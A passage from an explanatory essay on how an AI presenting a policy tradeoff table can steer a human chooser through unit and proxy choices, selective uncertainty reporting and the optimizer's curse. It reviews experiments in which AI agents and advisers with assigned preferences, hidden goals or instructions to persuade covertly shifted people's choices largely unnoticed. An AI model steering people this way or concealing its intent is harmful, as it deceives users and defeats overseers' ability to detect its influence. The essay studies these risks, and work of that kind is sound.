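Suppose half of the people that C refuses give up, and so do the other half after trying again. Under D, three quarters of the people refused get an answer once they rephrase. The AI can then fill the refusals column in two ways:

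| Policy | Refused at first (percent) | Never answered (percent) | Harmful requests answered (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 20 |

If the AI uses the first column, both policies are on the frontier and the chooser at a rate of 10 prefers C. If it uses the second, D dominates C and a dominance filter deletes C before she sees the table. The right column depends on whether making a nurse ask twice is a harm worth counting. That is a value judgement, but she sees only a heading and a list of correct numbers, so she has no reason to suspect that anyone made one.

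A proxy can do this more thoroughly than a unit can. She can convert "per million" back into a percentage herself, but she can't use a column of first refusals to work out how many people never got an answer. The AI would have to list the outcomes it considered measuring and say which ones it dropped. It could also run the dominance filter under each plausible proxy and keep any policy that passes under at least one. That would lengthen the table, but she could then decide what counts as a refusal with both policies in front of her.

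### Asking for weights in a better way

Swing weighting deals with range insensitivity by having the chooser compare the ranges directly. She imagines a policy that is worst on every metric and says which metric she would most like to move from its worst value to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and she scores the other swings against it. If the AI shows A, B and C, she would first cut harmful answers from 160 to 40. Cutting refusals from 4 to 1 percent is worth a quarter as much to her, so it gets 25 points. The weights are then 80 percent for harmful answers and 20 percent for refusals, and she picks C.

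*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared swing weights with two other methods. When people directly rated how important each metric was, their weights largely ignored the range. According to Monat, these direct ratings scored 0.12 on the index from 0 to 1, and swing weights scored 0.62. The trade-off procedure, which asks how much of one metric a person would give up for a gain on another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Swing weights and the trade-off procedure are both much better than direct ratings, but neither removes the bias.

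Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested the trade-off procedure on 336 people choosing an apartment. The weights derived from their answers depended on whether the questions compared the other metrics with the most important one or with the least important one. Asking both kinds of question reduced the bias. An AI that asks only one kind could steer the chooser through its choice of reference metric.

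Monat prefers to fix the scales in advance. The chooser uses her own experience and hopes to decide which values deserve the best and worst scores, and those endpoints stay the same whatever options the AI shows. If she sets refusals to run from 0 to 20 percent and harmful answers from 0 to 200, equal weights make one percentage point of refusals count as much as 10 harmful answers. But if the AI suggests 5 percent as the worst value for refusals, one point counts as much as 40 harmful answers and she picks B. She should therefore set the endpoints herself.

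### Showing several units, and counting consequences

The simplest remedy for unit effects is to show more than one unit. Pandelaere tested a version of this with people who could pay extra for faster delivery. They were more willing to pay for "31 days sooner" than for "one month sooner", but the difference disappeared when they had just judged the length of various periods in both days and months. Pandelaere adds that this shows only that people shown days and people shown months became alike, not which unit they ended up thinking in.

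Other results are less encouraging about showing several units. In *The Quantity Framing Effect*, a conference poster, Monnier and Thomas (2021) report that the unit people saw first still affected what they would pay after they had seen both units and could revise their answer. In *Is Consumer Valuation of Fuel Economy Influenced By the Metric Used*, Sussman and Kormos (2019) randomly assigned 1,883 Americans who intended to buy a car to one of seven conditions. People would pay most for fuel economy when they saw the full label with several metrics. This may be a signpost effect or column counting, but either way, showing several units for one concern is not neutral. An AI that gives harm in three units should therefore also give refusals in three units.

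Another remedy is to turn a metric into consequences people already care about. *Metric and Scale Design as Choice Architecture Tools* (Camilleri and Larrick, 2014) reports two online experiments in which people chose between a cheaper car and a more efficient one. The label gave either the amount of fuel used or its cost, over 100, 15,000 or 100,000 miles. These distances correspond to the American fuel label, a year's driving and roughly a car's lifetime (Columbia University's Earth Institute, *Helping Consumers See the Green Behind Fuel Economy*, 2014). People chose the efficient car most often when the label gave the fuel cost over 100,000 miles.

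In *Change in Labels Could Increase Interest in Fuel Efficiency*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Larrick says that the lifetime cost seems to help people understand fuel efficiency better. That may be part of the explanation, but the effect appeared whether or not the fuel savings covered the car's higher price. If people had only become better at the arithmetic, the label should have helped the efficient car mainly when it paid for itself. The size of the numbers probably also influenced their choices.

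For the chatbot, counting consequences would at least give the chooser a fact that the percentages leave out. Suppose it receives a million legitimate requests and a thousand harmful ones a day. Moving from C to D would then refuse 40,000 more legitimate requests a day and prevent two harmful answers. Her rate of 10 means that she considers 10,000 refused requests as bad as one harmful answer. She may never have thought of it that way, and if she now changes her rate, she is responding to new information about how many requests of each kind there are. The AI still has to use the same period for both columns. "730 fewer harmful answers a year for 40,000 more refusals a day" would be accurate but would make D look far better than it is.

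## What if uncertainty is reported for some options and not others?

Every number in the chatbot table is an estimate from a test on a sample. Suppose the AI tested policies C and D on 5,000 harmful requests each, and the chatbot answered 20 under C and 10 under D. These results give the table's rates of 40 and 20 per 10,000. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit these results reasonably well, are about 24 to 62 per 10,000 for C and about 10 to 37 for D.

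Leaving out one or both intervals can mislead the reader even if every printed number is correct. If the AI prints neither interval, the difference between C and D looks certain. But the intervals overlap, and if the two filters were equally leaky, separate tests would still give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. If the AI prints only D's interval, D looks less certain than C, although the AI tested both equally.

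A cautious chooser who judges each policy by the worst value she can see uses the top of the interval where the AI reports one and the plain estimate where it doesn't. The table below shows the resulting losses for the usual chooser, whose rate is 10, and for a colleague whose rate is 4.

| Intervals printed | Rate 10: C | Rate 10: D | Picks | Rate 4: C | Rate 4: D | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
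| Neither | 80 | 100 | C | 56 | 52 | D |
| D only | 80 | 117 | C | 56 | 69 | C |
| C only | 102 | 100 | D | 78 | 52 | D |
| Both | 102 | 117 | C | 78 | 69 | D |

The two people disagree when they see both intervals or neither. By printing just one, the AI can lead both of them to choose C or both to choose D.

Caveats in words can do the same. "Not tested on requests in other languages" is a fair warning beside D, but it misleads if it is equally true of C and the AI leaves it out there. The steering comes from leaving out the counterpart for C, not from adding an interval or a caveat to D, since either is relevant information.

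### Why visible uncertainty puts people off

Not everyone judges options by their worst case, but many people avoid options whose chances they don't know. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two urns, each holding a total of 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. People could win $100 by drawing a ball of a named colour. Most didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour won.

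No set of probabilities can explain this pattern. Someone who prefers the known urn for red seems to think red is less likely in the unknown one. Black would then have to be more likely in the unknown urn, but the same person prefers the known urn for black too.

A second example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, they often switch and prefer the bet on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 60 in 90. Adding yellow changes both bets equally, so it should not reverse the preference under the standard theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954.

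Ellsberg got these answers by questioning people informally, but he cites an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported them. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Letting people first draw a small sample from it, such as two red and two black balls, reduced their reluctance only somewhat. They would still pay much less to bet on it than on the known urn.

Ellsberg called what people were avoiding "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Many people, including Savage himself, kept their choices after Ellsberg showed them the inconsistency. So a chooser may dislike ambiguity and stand by that on reflection. But Ellsberg's subjects knew less about one of the urns, whereas the chatbot company has equally good evidence about C and D. A chooser who avoids D because only D is shown with an interval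 is responding to a difference in how the options are reported.

An interval also shows only part of the ambiguity. The interval for D accounts for chance in which 5,000 requests the AI sampled. It doesn't account for the possibility that real attackers write different requests from those in the test, so a narrow interval can make a poor test look reassuring.

An AI may be able to state uncertainty without losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw a numerical statement of uncertainty became less confident in the number but did not lose trust in its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der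 Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research with similar findings, though they thought it unclear how far these applied to the COVID-19 pandemic.

This means an honest AI can print intervals without losing credibility. It also suggests that an AI can print an interval only for D, lowering the chooser's confidence in D's number, without making her doubt the AI. But these studies examined trust in facts and figures, so they do not show how people choose between two options when only one has an interval.

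### When silence should count as bad news

In theory, a reader who is suspicious enough can defeat selective reporting. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers can check any claim for free, so the seller never lies, but he can still be vague. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does best by stating the true number.

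Now suppose the AI favours C and reports an interval only for D. A reader as sceptical as Grossman's buyer would assume that C's missing interval is as wide as its failure rate of 40 per 10,000 allows. The smallest test that gives exactly that rate has one failure in 250 requests, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 221 per 10,000. C would therefore look better to this reader if the AI reported C's real interval of 24 to 62.

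Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may hide any of them but not misreport them. The salesman never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full truth would. If x is the full data, r(x) the report and θ the quality, this means that

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides have the same average over all possible data. The left side can therefore never be higher than the right, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding anything that matters.

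Real readers are less suspicious than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or stay silent. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and those who expected to gain from silence tended to withhold more.

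A company choosing a safety policy is closer to the receivers who got no feedback. It makes the choice once and may never learn how C or D would have performed in a better test. The AI may get far more feedback on how people read a missing interval, as it may on defaults.

Even a perfectly sceptical chooser could not always apply the theory, because it assumes that she knows what information the AI has. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when the number of data items is secret. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies the case where the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is informed, and finds that the argument for full disclosure no longer holds.

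Suppose the chooser doesn't know whether the AI tested C on disguised harmful requests. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it ran the test, and a 50% chance that C would pass. An AI that favours C reports a pass and hides a failure. It therefore says nothing in half of cases because it ran no test, and in another quarter because C failed. If she hears nothing, the chance that the AI is hiding a failure is one third. If she knew that the AI had run the test, she could be certain from its silence that C had failed. Her doubt about whether the test was run makes it easier for an AI to hide a failure, but it also gives her reason to suspect an honest AI that never ran the test.

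To interpret a missing interval, the chooser also has to know which option the AI favours. A shopkeeper wants to sell, so his silence about a product suggests that something is wrong with it. Similarly, if the AI favours C, leaving out C's interval suggests that the interval is wide. But if the AI favours D, it may have left out C's interval because that interval was reassuringly narrow. If the AI ran out of space, she should infer nothing from the omission.

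Limited attention weakens the theory further. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but she can't tell how much worse they are. An AI that has run 30 tests on each policy but has room for only two columns is in the salesman's position.

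### How an honest search flatters its winners

A table can mislead even when the AI hides nothing about the options in it and has no favourite. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This can happen even when each estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to come top if its value has been overestimated.

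If the options are equally good and their errors follow the same bell curve, the size of the effect depends only on the number of options. On average, the best of three scores overstates its option's value by 0.85 standard errors, the best of 20 by about 1.9, and the best of 100 by about 2.5.

Suppose the AI tries 20 versions of policy C. Each refuses 4 percent of legitimate requests and has a true rate of 40 harmful requests answered per 10,000, but the AI sees only each version's results on a test of 5,000 harmful requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 9 per 10,000, so the best-looking version will appear to answer about 24 per 10,000 on average. (A bell curve would predict about 23, or 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, but counts of rare failures don't quite follow one.) An AI agent that repeats an experiment and reports only its best run makes its results look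 better than they are in the same way.

Picking that version does no harm here, since all 20 are equally good, but putting its score in the table makes C's loss for the usual chooser appear to be 64 instead of 80. If the other rows are accurate, D no longer looks best at any exchange rate, because the table shows C beating it at every rate above 1 and E beating it at every rate below 1.25. The colleague with a rate of 4 now picks C, although she would be better off with D. The AI has steered her just by trying 20 versions of C and only one of each other policy.

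The comparison would still be unfair if every option were searched equally hard. With tests of this size, the standard error is about 13 harmful answers per 10,000 for B and 4 for E, so trying 20 versions of each and keeping the best understates B's harmful answers by roughly three times as much as E's. This makes the whole frontier look better than it is, especially at the lenient end.

Printing an interval for every policy doesn't solve this problem. An ordinary 95 percent interval accounts for luck in one test, but not for the AI picking the luckiest of 20 results. In the example, the winner's interval lies entirely below the true rate of 40 in about 35 percent of searches, while a reader would expect a 95 percent interval to miss only 5 percent of the time.

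The curse is weaker when some options are clearly better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulated figures in 2007, but expected disappointment still fell as the true values moved further apart. An AI that fine-tunes a filter by comparing many similar settings is therefore especially prone to the curse.

### Fresh tests and one rule for uncertainty

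The simplest remedy is to test the selected version again on new requests. The luck from the first test doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average. If the true rate is 40 failures per 10,000 requests, the AI should expect about 20 failures in 5,000 new requests, compared with about 12 in the test that led to the version's selection. It has to report the new result separately, because pooling the two tests would give about 32 failures in 10,000 requests and keep half the underestimate. It also must not repeat the new test until it gets a result it likes.

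The AI should retest every policy it shows. If it retested only C, only C's row would lose its flattering bias, which would steer the chooser away from C. Retesting five policies takes 25,000 harmful test requests, which is easy for a chatbot but may be impossible when each measurement is a clinical trial or a year of river flow. Someone other than the AI, such as an auditor, can also run the new tests.

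Where new measurements cost too much, the AI can correct the scores it has. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which pull each score towards what was plausible before the test. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) mentions a similar article that appeared a year after theirs and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that can learn from all the candidates together how much they really differ. In a simple version,

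corrected score = average + (score − average) × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the typical difference between the candidates' true rates and their average, and e is the standard error. If s is 5 and e is 9, a score of 24 among candidates averaging 40 becomes about 36. If s is 0, it becomes 40. The weakness is that somebody has to estimate s, and an AI that picks a large s for the policies it favours and a small one for the rest can steer through the correction.

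The company should therefore also set a single rule for how the AI reports uncertainty, before seeing any results. The rule should fix the confidence level, the method and the size of the test, and apply them to every option and every metric. Refusal rates need intervals too, because printing intervals only for harmful answers makes the refusal rates look exact. If C refused 4 percent of 5,000 legitimate requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.5 to 4.6 percent. The same rule should cover verbal caveats, so that a warning true of several policies appears beside all of them. The AI should also list every test it ran, so that the chooser knows what a blank cell means.

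Even a uniform rule for reporting uncertainty leaves some choice in how to display it. D's interval is about 27 harmful answers per 10,000 wide, and C's is about 37. But D's interval is wider relative to its estimate, because its upper end is almost double the estimate, while C's is about one and a half times its estimate. D therefore looks more certain than C on a linear axis and less certain on a logarithmic one.

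Separate intervals can also hide how much the company knows about the difference between two policies. Suppose the AI ran both filters on the same 5,000 requests, and D blocked everything that C blocked plus ten more. If the filters were equally likely to miss harmful requests, all ten disagreements would favour the same filter only about one time in 500. So D almost certainly answers fewer harmful requests than C, even though their intervals overlap. The AI should therefore report an interval for the gap, which runs from about 10 to 37 per 10,000. At a rate of 10, D is better only if the gap is above 40, so the usual chooser can pick C with some confidence. At a rate of 4, D is better if the gap is above 16, so her colleague may want a larger test before deciding.

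## How far do people follow an AI that favours one option?

In the earlier examples, the AI steered the chooser by arranging a table. Most AI systems can also write and answer questions, so the chatbot company's AI could show all five policies in fair units, give an interval for every number, and then argue for D. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how far people follow an AI that favours one option. Experts chose between methods of analysis in one, readers picked an e-book in another, and people considered purchases and personal problems in the third. None of the three tested a tradeoff frontier, so effects on a frontier could be larger or smaller.

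### Experts and an agent with a random preference

People usually assume that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative.

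The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its farms, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board would count the service as a success if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. To estimate the gain, each participant had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and a Russian-language news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the share of participants who followed the agent on each decision.

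| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92 |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90 |
| How to compare farms | Levels of productivity after adjustment, or changes over time | 82 |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those that enrolled | 81 |

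A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and the researchers didn't tell the participants. The agent made the best honest case for that option. It could not distort the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on average. This overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignores the agent will still agree with it half the time by luck. Suppose that the lean settled a share s of the decisions and that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. Then

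s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86,

which gives s = 0.72. The trial's own main estimate is also 72 percentage points: participants were that much more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The effect is large for one decision and larger for a whole analysis. If each participant's four decisions were independent, about 55 percent of participants would choose the agent's favoured option every time, compared with 6 percent by chance. In practice, some people probably defer more than others, which would raise the 55 percent.

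The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences to measure the effect. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* lists this among the limits Anthropic acknowledged, along with the trial covering only one task. An ordinary agent might mention both options or favour one less strongly, and people would then presumably follow it less often.

Experience did not seem to protect people from being steered. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far people followed the agent. However, the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect. Older research on other tools suggests the same. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting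 difficult cancers when they used automated detection.

### From small decisions to the recommendation

The agent also favoured either rollout or discontinuation, again by coin flip, but participants followed this preference much less. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 54 percent recommended rollout when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it did not. In the main statistical model, the agent's preference changed the recommendation by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. The p-value was 0.037 before the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Studio Anthropic*. Both tests were one-sided, so they looked only for an effect in the agent's direction, the article adds. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values. The evidence for a direct effect is weak, partly because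 the 50 participants made only 50 recommendations, compared with 200 analytical decisions.

Participants were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when an agent argued against what that estimate implied, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.110).

The researchers explain the weaker effect by saying that participants already had an estimate by this stage and compared it with the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that knowing which options the agent favoured in the four analytical decisions was enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The difference is about ten recommendations,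 so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect could easily arise. If the advisers raise yields partly by getting farms to spend more, for example, the service might pass the board's threshold when yield is measured per hectare but fail it when yield is measured per unit of cost.

This is close to the division of labour that the alignment plans propose. The board made the value judgement when it set the threshold, and the analyst and the agent worked out the facts. The agent influenced the answer without arguing about the threshold, by making decisions that look technical. Similarly, the chatbot company's AI can make D dominate C by counting requests that were never answered instead of requests refused at first.

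### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

Every option was defensible, so no participant made an error just by agreeing with the agent. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. For example, an analyst who had never thought about weighting farms by production may hear a good reason for it and adopt it. Under the definition used for the chatbot example, this isn't steering, because new relevant information changed her choice.

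But if the coin had landed the other way, she would have heard an equally honest argument for giving every farm the same weight, and she would probably have accepted that too. Her decision then depends on which argument she hears. Most people, after hearing both, would presumably say that hearing only the first wasn't a good reason to choose as they did. So the agent can steer an analyst by giving her a good argument for one option and leaving out the argument for the other, even though the option she chooses is respectable.

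Analysts working without AI also choose methods for accidental reasons, and many use whatever their supervisor taught them. But they had different supervisors, so their habits partly cancel out when several teams study the same question. If all the teams use models that favour the same method, they may reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

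Refusing to use an agent has drawbacks too. Of the 11 additional analysts who chose to work without one, 6 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 participants. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes and the participants 65. Mediafax notes that the analysts who worked alone were less experienced on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent caused the difference. Still, an agent may well both prevent clear mistakes and decide questions that have no single right answer.

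An experiment on whether people follow an AI into a worse choice needs options that are clearly worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, from a joint project of the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, published such an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants provided three observations each, for a total of 699. Some faced financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be worse in recognisable ways, such as locking the buyer into a subscription or involving self-blame.

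Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular inferior option. Under its prompt, it scored 100 points if the user ended up with that option, 50 for another inferior one and 0 for the best. A third had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics. All three had the user's personality profile.

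The two advisers with a hidden goal multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about 5 to 8. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that people chose the poorer options "five to eight times more often", but this confuses odds with frequency. If 20 percent of people would prefer an inferior option anyway, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 5 gives 5 to 4, or 56 percent, and multiplying by 8 gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

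People can follow an AI into a choice that is worse by the experiment's own standard. But the choices were hypothetical, so participants did not have to live with the results, such as taking an unsuitable medication. One of the inferior financial options was a product that did not exist, so the adviser presumably had to make false claims to promote it. Checking the facts could expose those claims, but it would not reveal that an honest case for one method of analysis was one-sided.

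Adding influence tactics to the hidden goal did not reliably increase the effect, so banning the AI from using known manipulation techniques would not have protected these participants.

Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say "I don't know". Those shown deliberately wrong AI suggestions gave more answers than people without AI, were only about a third as accurate, and were almost twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect. A chooser who has no settled view of B and D may likewise overlook her own uncertainty once the AI recommends one.

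### Listing an option first compared with arguing for it

Unlike these two experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separates the effect of what an AI writes from the effect of where it places an option. The 2,012 participants, all frequent readers of e-books, browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

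Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row that users could swipe through. One version put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Another used the same display, but the model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third version added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in a fourth, the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

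The middle column of the table applies the same correction for luck as before. If 20 percent of people would choose a sponsored book anyway and p percent do choose one, the promotion changed (p − 20)/80 of the other choices. The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across people. People who noticed no promotion score zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (percent) | Choices changed (percent) | Detection accuracy (percent) |
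|---|---|---|---|
| Search, near the top | 22.4 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Chat, listed first | 26.8 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2 | 52 | 17.9 |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5 | 44 | 35.1 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7 | 26 | 9.5 |

Order alone had little effect. Search placement had no detectable effect, and listing sponsored books first in the chat beat the 20 percent baseline but was not significantly better than search placement. Instructing the AI to persuade added 34 percentage points over only listing sponsored books first, although the display was the same. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

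The experiment tested only the order of a list. The chatbot did not preselect any book, so the result does not show that defaults are harmless. For the chatbot company, the nearest equivalent to reordering the list is moving D to the top of the table. If the result carried over, that would change few choices, while a paragraph in favour of D might change many. It may not carry over fully, because a chooser can compare D's numbers with C's, while a reader has no figures to help her predict which novel she will enjoy.

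The participants also had little at stake. After choosing, they could keep the book or take one dollar, and about two thirds took the dollar. People who care that little about a choice may be easy to persuade. But people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had created real interest and that people were not just going along with it.

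The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. People could only keep that book or take the dollar, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have picked a different book after learning about the promotion.

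### Do people notice?

Most of the readers did not notice that the chatbot was promoting anything, but those who suspected bias could usually identify the sponsored books. Under open persuasion, 22 percent reported some bias, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. When the model hid its intent, only 15 percent reported bias, and 68 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

Instructing the model to hide its intent cut its influence by about half, from 52 percent of choices changed to 26 percent, though a different instruction might reduce it less. Hidden persuasion still changed about three times as many choices as listing the sponsored books first.

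In the Anthropic trial, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Someone who has come to believe an argument can give it as her reason without saying where she heard it, just as people rarely cite the textbook that taught them a method. The participants therefore weren't necessarily hiding anything, but the omission is a problem for anyone who reads such a report to find out how much the agent decided. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

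Asking people how they felt about the result would not help either. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had about as much influence on people who felt that the recommendation was their own as on those who gave the agent more of the credit. Participants who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others. A board would therefore learn little from a chooser who sincerely says they are sure the view is their own.

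People's satisfaction with an adviser is also a poor signal of whether it is steering them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 76 and 87 percent of participants called the advisers with a hidden goal helpful. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5 percent in the financial scenarios and 87.2 percent in the emotional ones, where one adviser with a hidden goal got 86.5 percent. Some participants volunteered that they suspected an ulterior motive, and more might have said so if the researchers had asked.

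Experts can fail to notice influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. Expertise may make it easier to find a respectable reason for a view that came from elsewhere. If so, someone with long experience of safety policy might give the board a particularly convincing defence of whichever policy the AI favoured.

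### Warnings and labels

If people don't notice that an AI favours an option, the company could tell them. In the book experiment, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book with both the warning and the label, compared with 61.2 percent without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the share at almost 50 percent, far above the 20 percent expected without promotion.

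Detection accuracy was only 35 percent in this group, although the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected sponsorship with bias when they answered the question. A reader who sees a label may take the book for an ordinary advertisement and still trust what the chatbot writes about it. If so, the figure understates how many people saw the labels, and this trust helps explain why the labels had so little effect.

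The warned group's share of kept books also fell by 5 points after the debriefing, about as much as in the two unwarned persuasion groups. Some people evidently reacted to the debriefing even though they knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books. They may have read the warning without applying it to the books they were considering.

A label that reads "the AI favours D" might work less well than a label on a promoted book, because readers know why a shop promotes a book, whereas a preference given without a reason can look like expert advice. It might work better if the company made the warning more informative, such as "this system recommended the strictest filter in nine of its last ten reports". The analysts in the Anthropic trial did not know that their agent had an assigned preference, so we can't tell from the trial how they would have responded to a warning.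 Telling them that a coin flip had decided which option the agent favoured would surely have weakened its influence, but there is no such simple explanation for an ordinary AI's preference.

### Taking a position first

The company could also ask the chooser for her view before the AI gives its own. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's team recommends either this or having the AI present the strongest arguments for both sides.

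Some analysts in the trial took a side before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed, a difference of 53 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect across all analytical decisions was 72 points, so analysts who had already taken a side were somewhat harder to move. But the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to take a side, and those who took one may have cared or known more about the question, which may explain the smaller effect.

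In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, everyone rated the options before talking to the adviser, and the adviser's hidden goal still changed their preferences. Recording a first opinion is therefore not enough to prevent a large shift. The experiment can't show whether rating the options first made the shift smaller, because no group skipped that step.

Asking first also leaves a record. If the chooser writes down C and later picks D, she and her board can see that something changed her mind and ask what it was. Without the record, she may sincerely believe she preferred D all along.

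Presenting the case for both options responds more directly to what went wrong in the trial, where each analyst heard a good case for only one. None of the three experiments tested this, though, and an AI that writes both cases can write one of them better. Turner suggests instructing the agent in advance to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives before he signs an analysis. For the cooperative, the agent could do most of this with numbers. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and the agent could run them all and report how many pass the board's threshold. If 15 pass, the agent's preferences hardly matter. If eight pass, the board can see that the recommendation depends on questions that the data do not settle.

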